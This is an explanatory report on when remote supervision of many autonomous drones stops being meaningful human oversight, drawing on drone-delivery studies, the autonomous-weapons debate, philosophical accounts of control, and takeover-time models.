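# When remote supervision of many autonomous aircraft stops being meaningful human oversight

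## What a remote supervisor of many aircraft does

Small autonomous aircraft deliver takeaway food, spray crops, guard buildings and fly for police forces, usually with nobody on the ground steering them. A remote supervisor on the ground is still in charge. The supervisor watches one or more aircraft on a screen and may step in when something goes wrong. In aviation law, the supervisor is usually the remote pilot in command, who is directly responsible for an aircraft's flight and has the final say over it.

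Until recently, US approvals for flights beyond the pilot's line of sight generally required one pilot for each drone. Regulators in several countries now let one person take charge of several, and in some cases dozens. The number of aircraft in the air per supervisor is the supervision ratio, written 1:N, or m:N where a team of m people shares N aircraft. The motive for raising it is economic. One pilot per drone "kills the economics" of a large fleet, according to DroneXL (2026), and Uber and Zipline are aiming for a million deliveries a day (Chen, 2026, *Uber aims for 1 million daily drone deliveries with Zipline partnership*).

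### An hour at the desk

Wing, Alphabet's drone-delivery company, has opened remote operations centres in Palo Alto and the Dallas–Fort Worth area. Blanks writes in *Wing unveils first-of-its-kind Remote Operations Center for drone delivery* that the pilots there have no joystick and no view from any drone's camera. Software plans each route and the aircraft flies it. The system also runs its own health checks, flags faults and responds to contingencies, so an ordinary delivery needs no human action.

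The pilot is left mostly to monitor weather, other air traffic, the state of the whole system, and any alerts. Wing's *Our commitment to a safer way to deliver* describes the same division, with onboard software checking the aircraft and certified pilots making the safety decisions about local weather and traffic. DroneDJ reports that pilots also check on their monitors that landed drones sit properly on their charging pads, and send ground staff to move any that don't.

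*OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) describes a detailed recreation of this desk. Oregon State University researchers, working with Wing, put six of the company's pilots through simulated 60-minute shifts in a Wing training facility to measure workload as the number of aircraft grew. The simulated service covered an area of 37 by 20 miles around Dallas–Fort Worth. About 30 drones were in the air at a time in the lighter shifts, while the heavier shifts averaged 76 and peaked at 96, out of a fleet of 446.

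Each pilot had two monitors. The left one showed Wing's delivery interface with the drones in flight, with the airport weather report in the top corner. Most of the right one showed crewed aircraft in the area, using the position signals they broadcast (ADS-B), with a chat window down the side. The hour was divided into six ten-minute blocks, with an event in every second block. First, one crewed aircraft came close enough to need watching. Later two did, with some overlap. In the last block, the weather worsened.

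The pilots used the interface mostly to look things up. They clicked or hovered on a crewed aircraft to read its details, scrolled through the menu of Wing drones, and dragged or zoomed the maps. Their main decision was whether to pause the service, which stopped any more drones from taking off. The bad weather warranted a pause, but the researchers designed the crewed-aircraft encounters so that none of them did.

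Eye-tracking glasses showed that the pilots looked most at the traffic display and second most at Wing's own interface. A person in charge of ninety drones may therefore spend much of the shift watching other operators' aircraft. That is reasonable if a low-flying helicopter is the more likely source of trouble, but it depends heavily on the drones being able to fly safely without intervention.

The weather block is the most instructive. The pilots knew roughly when to expect a new report, which came as a line of code. In the high-wind version, 16012KT changed to 17022KT, meaning that the wind had risen from 12 knots to 22, and nothing else in the line changed except the time stamp. Pilots often took some time to notice the update, and a few had still not paused the service when the researchers questioned them minutes later. Adams and colleagues think these pilots had probably not seen the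 change. A plain text slide stood in for Wing's usual weather tools, so the delay is poor evidence of how fast a pilot would react on a working day. But the block gives a fair idea of the kind of task left to pilots when software flies dozens of aircraft without help. They had to notice the rising wind by rereading one line of text, then decide to stop launching.

Weather is also the most common hazard at Flytrex, another company that delivers in Dallas. Its remote pilot Trevor Wischnewsky supervises up to ten drones at the busiest times, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a profile in MIT Technology Review. Wischnewsky recalled intervening to bring a drone back safely when the wind picked up seconds after take-off. This was presumably one of the easier cases, since the pilot had a reason to be looking at that drone just then.

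Zipline, which flies in the United States, Japan and several African countries, calls this supervisor a fleet commander. The duties in its job advertisement, *Fleet Commander (RPIC)*, include planning before flights, a briefing before each shift, continuing checks on weather and systems, and monitoring the airspace. After about two weeks of initial training, the person hired becomes the "responsible person in charge for all uncrewed aircraft arriving, departing, and aloft". The job pays $45 to $48 an hour.

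### In, on, over and out of the loop

People who have moved from flying one aircraft to supervising several tend to compare the work to air traffic control. James McDanolds once worked at Flirtey, a delivery company in Reno, under a waiver for up to ten drones at night. "We had to think like air traffic controllers instead," he recalls in AIN's *Drone Industry Faces Talent Crunch as BVLOS Rules Near Finish Line*. Blanks also compares Wing's centres to air traffic control.

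A drone supervisor's control room resembles an air traffic controller's more closely than the work does. A controller directs aircraft that each have a pilot aboard, who can look out of the window and depart from an instruction in an emergency. The supervisor's aircraft are flown by software, with no one aboard to catch the mistake if it misjudges a situation.

Engineers have more exact terms for how closely a person is involved in a machine's decisions, though they use them loosely. The loop is the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. A person *in* the loop is part of that cycle, and the system waits for their action or approval before going on. A person *on* the loop watches a system that acts by itself, and can interrupt it. A person *over* the loop is a step further back. *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control*, a white paper by Blanks, Cook and colleagues for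 the standards body ASTM, uses the phrase for someone who monitors the automation and can give it guidance, while the automation has the authority to act without asking. A person *out of* the loop has no part in the cycle.

"Out of the loop" also has a second meaning, which matters more for safety. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use it to describe someone who has not been taking part in control and must rebuild an understanding of the situation before acting. A supervisor whose job is to be on the loop can be out of the loop in this sense after a quiet hour.

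Companies do not always distinguish between a human "in", "on" and "over" the loop. One drone-delivery firm, describing its system in Aerospace America, wants to keep "a human in the loop", by which it means one pilot overseeing up to ten drones that fly themselves. Under the usual definitions, that pilot is on the loop, or over it.

A deeper problem with this vocabulary is that a single label for the whole job hides the supervisor's different roles in different loops. NASA's m:N Working Group brings together people from government, industry and universities who work on flying many aircraft with few people. Aptima's *m:N Working Group Meeting Summary* (2025) records that the group's July 2025 discussion of humans in, on and over the loop led to the question "what loop?" Drone operations involve several loops at once. One keeps the drone level, another steers it along its route, and a third,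 on the ground, determines whether the next order should take off. In the Oregon State trials, the pilots were out of the first loop and over the second. When the weather changed, they were in the third, because launches continued until they acted.

### Ratios in use

The ratios of remote pilots to aircraft that are approved or in use range from 1:3 to the equivalent of 1:300. A panel of regulators gave several of these figures at a July 2025 meeting. Scott Griffith of New Zealand's Civil Aviation Authority said the maximum was 1:3 for agricultural flights, which stay close to the ground. Andrew Hately of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, said typical European operations run at 1:4, with some operators reaching 1:10 beyond visual line of sight. He also described a light show in which two pilots flew 600 drones, helped by four observers and a project manager.

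The light show has the highest ratio of aircraft to supervisors, but it is weak evidence about delivery because supervising 300 show drones is closer to supervising one large aircraft than 300 small ones. Show drones typically fly one rehearsed pattern over a cleared site, and the supervisor's practical choice is whether to continue or stop them all.

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has raised the number of drones one pilot may supervise in steps. *The BVLOS Revolution Continues*, written by Player and Stoltz for the drone maker Skydio, reports that the FAA let the Las Vegas police put one pilot in charge of up to four drones in September 2025 and gave the New York Power Authority a similar approval in January 2026. According to DroneXL, the regulator's central question was workload. Sunflower Labs, which makes security drones, has a waiver for six, according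 to Design & Development Today's *Startup Granted FAA Waiver*. The company calculates that because each drone can fly up to eight hours a day, six in the air at any time can serve at least 18 installed systems. One pilot can therefore cover three times as many systems as the one-to-six ratio suggests.

The delivery companies have gone much further. *Australia Leads Wing's Latest Drone Delivery Expansion* (Warwick) reports that Wing's Australian approvals let one pilot oversee up to 50 drones in the air. Zipline (2026), in slides for an international aviation event in May, lists a ratio of 1:100 among the key approvals behind its American operations. AIN expects the proposed US rule known as Part 108 to allow 100 or 200 aircraft per operation. The rule was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

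These ratios are upper limits, and supervisors may usually watch far fewer aircraft. Zipline's slides give about 3,000 deliveries a day worldwide. If the average flight lasted half an hour, roughly 60 aircraft would be in the air at any moment, averaged over day and night and spread across every country the company serves. It therefore seems unlikely that one supervisor often watches close to a hundred. The large ratios mostly allow for future traffic, so there is little experience of working at them.

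The numbers are also hard to compare with one another. The working group has since dropped "m:N" from its name, and Commercial UAV News explained that the ratio alone is not very informative because the number of aircraft one person can manage also depends on the density of air traffic, the size of the area to be monitored, and the person's exact role. Adding people does not simply divide the workload, either. Hately told the panel about operations in which going from one operator to two had caused confusion because nobody had defined the roles clearly enough.

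### Authority, responsibility and accountability

Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA) tells the public in *Drone delivery services* that delivery companies "always have a licensed drone pilot at the helm". When Wing started its Canberra service, CASA said that pilots "will know instantly" if a drone departs from its standard mission, and that the operator would then decide whether landing it was the safest course, according to Australian Aviation's *Wing drone delivery service takes flight*. Wing's approvals now allow one pilot to supervise up to 50 aircraft, and that pilot has no joystick. Being at the helm used to mean several things, which are easier to consider separately.

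Andy Lacher, chief technologist for future airspace operations at NASA's Langley Research Center, defined authority, responsibility and accountability for the July 2025 meeting. Authority is "the power to give orders and/or make decisions". Responsibility, which is closely tied to authority, is the duty to carry an assigned task through to a successful conclusion. Accountability is the obligation to answer for what a responsible entity has done, which Lacher distinguished from legal liability. The wording comes from a 2022 ASTM report, which Blanks and colleagues also quote.

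A pilot alone in a cockpit has the authority to make decisions, the responsibility for keeping clear of other aircraft, and accountability for the outcome. Automation divides these between people and software. When a delivery drone swerves to avoid a helicopter, the software has the authority and responsibility that people delegated to it, but it cannot be held accountable for the outcome. Lacher holds that only a human or a human organisation can be accountable, however much authority and responsibility people delegate to machines.

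Blanks and colleagues reason in the same way and compare the case with maintenance, where an airline can send an engine to an outside workshop but still has to answer for the quality of the work. The comparison is a sound defence of the principle, but it makes the supervisor's position look easier than it is. The airline can check the engine before anyone flies with it, whereas the supervisor may learn of the swerve only after the drone has made it.

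The same white paper distinguishes control of an aircraft from command of it. Automation can take over the flying while a human remains pilot in command, with the power to break the rules in an emergency. US regulations give that power only to the pilot in command, not to the company. Blanks and colleagues leave open how command changes when one person commands several flights at once, and how much of the job a pilot in command can still do without a way to take direct control.

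When an approval raises N from 4 to 50, the same person stays in charge and must still answer for every flight. That person's power over each flight may shrink without anyone having decided that it should. At what point does the supervisor no longer have control?

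## What makes human oversight meaningful

Campaigners, diplomats and philosophers have argued since 2013 about what makes human control of weapons meaningful. *Killer Robots* (2013) is an early source of the phrase "meaningful human control". It was published by Article 36, a British organisation that works to limit the harm weapons do, in response to a government promise that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control".

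Article 36 thought the promise was too vague to rely on. Two years earlier, Britain's Ministry of Defence had described an uncrewed aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. The ministry thought that making such an aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be only a small technical step, and that this could be lawful if the system applied the laws of war properly. Since someone would have launched the aircraft and told it what to look for, a government could still say that a human was in control.

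### From Article 36 to Geneva

The word "meaningful" was meant to rule out control in name only. The campaign group Article 36 wanted the operator to have adequate information about the target area, why the system had proposed a target, and the likely effects of an attack. The operator also had to start the attack by a positive action, and the people who assessed the information and carried out the attack had to be accountable for the result. Setting a mission's parameters beforehand was not enough. In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) added that pressing a button when a computer prompts it was not enough either.

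Article 36 came close to the problem of supervision ratios in its 2013 paper, where it wrote that human control stops being meaningful if an autonomous weapon is making multiple attacks that each need timely consideration. This limit depends on the number of decisions that need a person's thought, which may be very different from the number of machines. One person might be able to supervise fifty aircraft that rarely need a decision, but fail with three that need one at the same moment.

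Article 36 wanted "meaningful human control" over *individual attacks*, but people soon used the phrase without specifying individual attacks. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, pointed out the resulting ambiguity in *Considering how meaningful human control might move the discussion forward*. The phrase could refer to control over a weapon system, its critical functions, or each attack, and UNIDIR asked people to say which they meant. Drone regulators have the same choice between control over each aircraft and control over the whole fleet.

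The formal talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In 2023 its member states asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement, and the Dutch chair revised a "rolling text" from 2024, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The July 2024 version counted a weapon as autonomous even if it needed "only nominal human input after activation". In *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), Article 36 supported this wording because it prevented states from keeping a weapon out of the definition by giving someone a token task.

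By December 2025, the *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the GGE on LAWS expert group, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of engagements a weapon may undertake on its own. Someone should be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or the weapon should be able to disable itself. The people in charge should understand what the weapon can and cannot do. States should also counter automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself.

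Human Rights Watch's *statement to ccw gge consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected in January that the group had deleted from its draft text a requirement for a weapon's effects to be predictable and explainable to those responsible for its use. The *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) suggests that a similar requirement was in the draft report by July. The campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) objected more broadly that the talks focused so much on compliance with existing law that they risked playing down human control itself.

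The experts finished in September 2026 with a report that, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), did not reflect all the progress they had made. By then, 76 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft elements. They included a majority of the convention's parties (70 of 128), but the convention works by consensus among all parties. During the deciding conference in November, the International Committee of the Red Cross was still urging states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to preserve "meaningful human control".

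The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to develop rules within two years. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters story in The News International. The compromise left open whether the rules would be legally binding, and NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) noted that they could be optional.

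Even binding rules on autonomous weapons would not cover a food-delivery drone. The weapons debate is still useful here because its participants had to explain why having a human present is not enough to put a human in control. They relied on philosophers for a detailed answer.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) start from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza. On this theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see every reason to go out and help a stranger but still be unable to do it, so the process does not respond to reasons. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but the process is not their own because the reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and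 van den Hoven extend the theory to actions that pass through a machine and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

The first condition, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts that bear on them. Good results so far do not prove that a system meets this condition, because it also covers what the system would do if the facts were different. Their example is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but did so by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would therefore have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

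A delivery drone could have the same defect. If it avoids crewed aircraft only by the position signals they broadcast, it may have a perfect record for years over a city where every helicopter broadcasts, and still fly into the first one that does not. The drone would be tracking a radio signal rather than the human reason for keeping clear of aircraft, which is to avoid hitting people.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the relevant reasons to be those of designers, legislators and other people along the chain, as well as the supervisor's. The reasons also don't have to be good. If a commander knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack and it does what the commander wanted, the weapon is under meaningful human control and the commander is guilty. Control is therefore a different property from safety or decency.

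*Tracing* is the condition that some person can properly answer for what the system does. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand both its capabilities and likely effects, and that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. This person need not be in control at the moment of an accident. A drunk driver may be unable to steer properly when they crash, but their responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

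Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the example of an airliner's collision-avoidance system. Pilots can override it but normally defer to it in a split-second emergency. A pilot is supposed to check beforehand, or have someone else check, that the system will allow them to do what they ought to do. If the pilot skipped this check and then could not prevent a collision, the pilot is responsible because of that omission. If the pilot did everything right and the designers had misunderstood their own system, the designers are responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that designers have a duty not to make such checks unreasonably hard.

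The same person must understand both the machine's limits and their own responsibility for its use. Programmers may know exactly where a machine fails but assume that its commanders will decide when to use it, while the commanders accept that duty but overestimate the machine. Then nobody satisfies the tracing condition, and there is a gap in responsibility. This could easily happen at a drone company if the engineers know which aircraft the avoidance software fails to detect, but the remote pilot knows only that the law puts the pilot in charge.

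### Conditions for the person at the desk

Tracking and tracing describe a whole system of people and machines. They are less helpful for deciding whether one person on one shift can do anything about a fault. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask that narrower question. They are a group of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers, and they treat "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as synonyms. Oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, they argue, so it is effective when the person doing it can reduce risk. This takes four things:

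- *Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work gives the person only a "pseudo-option".
- *Epistemic access* is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including which action would help. The knowledge can be incomplete, provided it is enough for the purpose.
- *Self-control* is the ability to decide on any available course of action and carry it through. It includes being able to keep paying attention.
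- *Fitting intentions* are a real wish to reduce the risk, weighed sensibly against other people's interests.

They illustrate self-control with an example that closely resembles drone supervision. If overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering, the oversight is ineffective. Boredom is then a defect of the job, which an employer could not fix by telling the supervisor to concentrate.

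Few supervisors want a crash, but conflicting roles can still make the condition of fitting intentions hard to meet. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who must both hire the best candidates and correct an unfair hiring system. A drone supervisor whose employer counts completed deliveries has a similar conflict when deciding whether to pause the service. Sterz and colleagues also suspect that people who must file a report after overriding a system will sometimes not override it, because they fear having no good explanation.

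On their account, anyone who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control over a risk is also morally responsible for it, so effective oversight is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. The results of *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment that simulated an overseer's role, fit this account. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash than those with one. This is evidence about how responsible people feel, which may not match what they could have prevented.

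Other researchers have found the four conditions practical enough to use. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) extends them into advice on designing interfaces and jobs, and Sterz and colleagues compare them with the oversight article of the EU's AI Act. Effectiveness comes in degrees, however, and Sterz and colleagues leave open the large question of how much is enough in a given setting.

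### A four-step test

The conditions cover what a supervisor must have, but not the order in which things go wrong. This report's own test, below, sets out that order for one aircraft in one emergency that its software will not resolve by itself. The supervisor must first notice the problem, then understand it, act in time, and change the outcome. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Step | What has to happen | Conditions it draws on | Probability, if the earlier steps succeeded |
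|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The supervisor becomes aware that something is wrong with this aircraft | Epistemic access, self-control | 0.9 |
| Understand | The supervisor learns enough to choose a command that would help | Epistemic access | 0.9 |
| Act in time | The supervisor gives the command while it can still help | Self-control, fitting intentions, causal power | 0.7 |
| Change the outcome | The aircraft carries out the command, and this prevents or reduces the harm | Causal power | 0.9 |

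The chance that the supervisor succeeds is the product of the four:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(N) \times P(U \mid N) \times P(A \mid N, U) \times P(C \mid N, U, A)$$

*N*, *U*, *A* and *C* stand for the four steps in order, and the vertical bar means "given that". With the invented figures, the result is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.51. Out of 100 such emergencies, the supervisor notices 90, understands 81, acts in time in about 57 and changes the outcome in about 51. The supervisor therefore fails in almost half of the cases, even though three of the four steps each work nine times out of ten.

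The product can never be higher than its lowest factor. A perfect radio link might raise the last step from 0.9 to 1, but the total would rise only from 51% to 57%. Raising the chance of acting in time from 0.7 to 0.9 would bring it to 66%. To succeed in 95% of emergencies, a supervisor would need each of four equally reliable steps to work about 98.7% of the time.

Each probability is conditional on the steps before it, so the formula does not require the steps to be independent. However, the probabilities cannot be measured in whatever settings are convenient and then multiplied. For example, someone waiting for an alarm in a simulator may act in time nine times out of ten. A supervisor who notices the fault late, in the middle of a quiet shift, has less time left to act, so 0.9 would be the wrong probability to use.

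The Oregon State pilots show why each step needs separate attention. They apparently failed at the first step by missing the rising wind, but they had a working command and the authority to use it, so a review of their powers would have found nothing wrong.

The result measures the supervisor's contribution and is a poor measure of how safe the flights are. If the software leaves one dangerous emergency unresolved in every 10,000 flights, a supervisor who succeeds 51% of the time reduces this to about one in 20,000. If it leaves one in ten million, the flights are extremely safe even without a supervisor. A fleet can therefore be safe when its oversight is only nominal, or dangerous despite an excellent supervisor. The formula also ignores the harm a supervisor can do by intervening when the software was right, and Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people sometimes override accurate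 systems.

The formula does not include the supervision ratio either. Adding aircraft matters only if it lowers one of the four probabilities, for example because the supervisor is busy with another drone. Oversight has no natural cut-off at which it becomes nominal. A supervisor who succeeds in half of all emergencies makes a real contribution, but perhaps too small a one for an air taxi with passengers. But if any of the four probabilities is close to zero, the oversight is nominal, however high the others are.

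### Control at design time and over the fleet

A drone company could object that this test measures the wrong kind of human control. Its engineers decided long before the flight how the aircraft should respond to a helicopter or a failing motor, and they had months to consider it, far longer than any supervisor has in an emergency. The supervisor can also pause the whole service with one command. The company might therefore argue that meaningful oversight shouldn't depend entirely on whether one person can rescue one drone.

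Article 36's 2013 position is the least compatible with this objection, because it requires control over each attack and rejects mission parameters as a substitute. But its reasons apply only partly to civil drones. The law of war requires a moral judgement about each attack, such as whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, and Article 36 holds that only a human can make it. An ordinary delivery involves no such judgement, but one that goes wrong may, for instance if the drone must come down either on a road or in a playground.

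The draft elements from the Geneva talks permit much more control in advance. Limits on area, duration and the number of engagements work without anyone watching at the time. The ICRC considers testing and predictability throughout a weapon's life essential to meaningful human control. This is sensible, since nobody can supervise a machine whose behaviour they cannot anticipate. But the Geneva draft also asks for timely deactivation or a self-disabling mechanism, so it does not rely on good design alone.

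Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the objection the most support. In their account, people can have control without being close to the event in time or space, and a system may track its designers' reasons even where it does not track the operator's. They would also count changes to the surroundings as a means of control, such as separate lanes that keep automated cars away from cyclists. The equivalent for drones might be airspace that helicopters do not enter. A fleet could therefore be under meaningful human control even if no supervisor could intervene, as long as some person satisfies the tracing condition. However, they doubt that official procedures are enough to ensure that someone does, because a rule can require a commander to understand a weapon without providing the training to do so.

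Sterz and colleagues take a middle position on what counts as oversight. A person can oversee a system by adjusting its parameters, stepping in while it runs, or reversing its decisions, and several people can share responsibility for the same risk. But they do not count engineering decisions as oversight in themselves, and an overseer still needs the power to affect the risk.

People can control an aircraft through its design, but that does not mean its remote supervisor controls it. If a company's safety case rests on its engineers, then those engineers and the managers who approved their work should be held responsible for its failures. Adding a remote pilot who cannot affect those failures does not increase human control, and it may hide who has that control.

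Control over the whole fleet fits the test more easily, because the four steps can be applied to the fleet as a single object. When the wind rises or a software update turns out to be faulty, one pause command may be the right response, and a single supervisor can give it for three hundred drones as easily as for three. A light show at 1:300 may therefore have a real supervisor. But a pause on launches does nothing for a drone that is already in the air with a failing motor. The supervisor could perhaps order every drone in the city to land at once. Sterz and colleagues would call that a real option, if an unattractive one, but it would land forty-nine healthy drones in unplanned places because one is failing.

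## How long an emergency lasts and how long a supervisor needs

A drone that loses all lift at 400 feet, the usual ceiling for small drones in the United States, hits the ground in about five seconds. A drone with a low battery may have five minutes left to land. A supervisor with the same screen and authority in both emergencies could reliably handle the low battery but be too slow to help with the loss of lift.

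Whether a supervisor can act in time depends on two durations. The *time budget* runs from the first sign of a problem to the last moment when an intervention still helps. The *takeover time* runs from that first sign, or from the alert, to an effective command. If the takeover time is longer than the time budget, the supervisor's command comes too late to help.

### From the fault to the command

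Suppose a helicopter is converging with a drone whose software cannot resolve the conflict. The drone's sensors must detect the helicopter, and a radio link must carry the data to the control room. The supervisor must notice the alert, switch attention from whatever else was on the screen, work out what is happening, decide what to do and enter a command. The link must carry the command back to the drone, which must then move far enough to avoid the helicopter.

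Engineers have timed most of this chain, but for aircraft much larger than delivery drones. *A Model of Unmanned Aircraft Pilot Detect and Avoid Maneuver Decisions* (Guendel, Kuffner and Maki, 2017) models how remote pilots respond to a detect-and-avoid system (the sensors, software and procedures that keep an uncrewed aircraft away from other aircraft). Its delays were fitted to simulator experiments and to recordings of pilots talking to a controller. *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems* (Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean, 2024) lists the delays that industry standards allow for the equipment. *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Monk, Rorie and colleagues) measured how much switching between aircraft impaired pilots' performance in a NASA simulator.

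| Link in the chain | Time it takes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Onboard detection | Depends on the sensor's range and the closing speed | |
| Downlink and display | Up to 1.5 seconds | Stroeve and colleagues |
| Noticing the alert, diagnosis and decision | 5 seconds on average | Guendel and colleagues |
| Switching attention | 2 to 3 seconds more, if the display was showing another aircraft | Monk and colleagues |
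| Command entry | 3 seconds on average | Guendel and colleagues |
| Uplink | Up to 1 second | Stroeve and colleagues |
| Aircraft response | 10 seconds for a 30-degree turn, at 3 degrees a second | Arithmetic |

If the equipment is as slow as the standards allow, the command reaches the aircraft about 13 seconds after detection, and the turn takes another 10 seconds. Pilots of large aircraft usually also ask air traffic control for permission. That took 11 seconds on average in the recordings, longer than noticing, deciding and typing combined. Pilots may skip this request when the alert is at its most urgent.

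The 5-second figure is partly a judgement. Pilots averaged 3.9 seconds in the experiment that supplied most of the model's numbers, but Guendel and colleagues chose a longer time because pilots who come to a laboratory to avoid traffic may be primed to do it quickly.

The radio link can also be much slower than the standards allow. Tabassum and Bai (2021), in *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control for Unmanned Aircraft*, put the round-trip delay at 0.2 to 10 seconds. Two aircraft closing at 180 knots cover half a nautical mile in ten seconds. A delay that long uses up time and leaves the pilot reacting to outdated positions. A turn that was safe when the helicopter was at its displayed position may be dangerous by the time the drone begins it.

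Tabassum and Bai therefore have the aircraft calculate how long it can safely wait for a command from its pilot. If none arrives in time, the onboard system acts alone. Otherwise, the software adjusts the command to the current situation while trying to keep the kind of manoeuvre the pilot wanted. In 10,000 simulated encounters, this raised the use of pilot commands by about 16% compared with an ordinary onboard system, without causing any near mid-air collisions. No human pilots took part, so the simulations did not measure how quickly people respond. But the design is a sensible way to deal with slow responses, because the aircraft does not depend on a command that may come too late.

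### The slow tail

Both durations vary from one emergency to the next, so it is better to treat them as distributions than as single numbers. Call the takeover time *T* and the time budget *B*. The chance that the supervisor acts in time is

$$P(T \le B) = \int_0^\infty P(T \le b)\, f_B(b)\, db$$

where $f_B$ is the probability density of the time budget, and the right-hand side assumes that *T* and *B* are independent. In words, one takes each possible budget, asks how often the supervisor would meet it, and weights the answer by how common that budget is.

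The average takeover time does not appear in this formula, and it can be quite misleading. Guendel and colleagues model the time to notice and plan as an exponential distribution with a mean of 5 seconds, and the time to enter the command as another with a mean of 3. If the two are independent, the total has a mean of 8 seconds, and the chance that it exceeds *t* seconds is

$$P(T > t) = \frac{5e^{-t/5} - 3e^{-t/3}}{2}$$

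A pilot who needs 8 seconds on average will be too late 20% of the time if only 12 seconds are available. With 24 seconds, the failure rate falls to 2%. Reducing it to one in a thousand takes about 39 seconds, nearly five times the mean. The model uses an exponential shape for convenience, and long delays may well be more common in reality, since it doesn't account for a pilot who never looks up.

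Williams (2019), in *Minimum Information Requirements for an Unmanned Aircraft System Detect-and-Avoid Traffic Display*, wanted traffic encounters to be somewhat surprising, because pilots in earlier experiments had met one after another and knew what to expect. Thirty-two instrument-rated pilots flew a simulated firefighting mission of about 45 minutes for the FAA. They believed their main job was to find and photograph burning trees. Five aircraft set off alerts during the flight, and two of them required the pilot to manoeuvre. One of those two alerts came with a sound and the other was silent. Half the pilots also had an alert box in their main field of view.

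Pilots took an average of 21 seconds to begin avoiding the other aircraft with a sound, 40 seconds without one, and 52 seconds with neither the sound nor the box. The most important result is that five of the sixteen pilots in this last group never noticed the alert, while every pilot in the other groups did. Williams gave those five a nominal time of 67 seconds, just above the slowest real response, so the eleven who did respond must have averaged about 45 seconds. Neither 45 nor 52 seconds describes the group well, because no realistic time budget would have been long enough for the nearly one-third of pilots who missed the alert.

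Assuming that *T* and *B* are independent is also generous. An aircraft that appears late from an awkward direction leaves little time and is probably harder to understand, so long takeover times and short budgets may occur together. Londner and Moss (2017) make a similar point about the collision-avoidance system in airliners in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*. Simulations that treat pilots as equally responsive in every encounter can underestimate the risk in encounters where pilots are unlikely to respond.

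### Time budgets for different emergencies

Without air resistance, a falling drone would take $\sqrt{2h/g}$ seconds to reach the ground from height *h*, or 5.0 seconds from 400 feet (122 metres). With drag, a drone with a terminal speed of 20 metres per second would take about 7.5 seconds, of which the link and the display alone may use 2.5. Someone already watching the right drone with a finger on a parachute button might occasionally succeed, but a parachute also needs height to open, so it has to fire automatically to be of any use here.

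The time available to avoid a converging aircraft depends mostly on how far away the sensors can detect it. At a closing speed of 180 knots, the distance between two aircraft shrinks by three nautical miles a minute. The simulated aircraft in the NASA study could detect position broadcasts from 15 nautical miles away, which would give five minutes' warning at that speed, and could detect other aircraft by radar from 8 nautical miles, which would give 2 minutes 40 seconds. A small drone that could detect a helicopter from one nautical mile away would have 20 seconds, including the time needed to turn.

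The standards for large uncrewed aircraft aim to keep them "well clear" of others, with a wide margin before a collision. An aircraft is no longer well clear when another is on course to pass within 4,000 feet horizontally, is within 450 feet vertically, and is less than about 35 seconds from its closest approach. A yellow alert gives the pilot time to consult air traffic control before acting. A red alert calls for immediate action because the software predicts a loss of well clear within about 25 seconds. A collision would be roughly a minute away at that point, so a pilot who responds somewhat late may fail to stay well clear but still have time to avoid a collision.

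If the aircraft come closer still, some systems issue a last-resort instruction such as "climb". Pilots are expected to respond in 5 seconds to the first instruction and 2.5 seconds to any later one, and the standard model of an airline pilot uses the same figures. Stroeve and colleagues found that remote pilots in a simulator took a reassuring 2.8 seconds on average, but individual responses ranged from under one second to over ten, which is more than twice the time allowed for a first instruction.

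Stroeve and colleagues also simulated the effect of a delay in 72 encounters between two uncrewed aircraft, with both pilots following the guidance for staying well clear. Adding ten seconds for a call to air traffic control raised the share of encounters in which the aircraft lost that separation from 2.8% to 9.7%. With realistic sensor errors, the share rose from 0.8% to 4.2%.

Faster responses were not always better, however. In one simulated encounter, pilots who responded to each change of guidance within 4.5 seconds kept swerving back and forth and never got past each other, while pilots who took 14.5 seconds passed successfully. Real people would presumably not keep swerving for minutes. But each pilot's turn changes the guidance the other receives, so responding quickly does not guarantee a good result.

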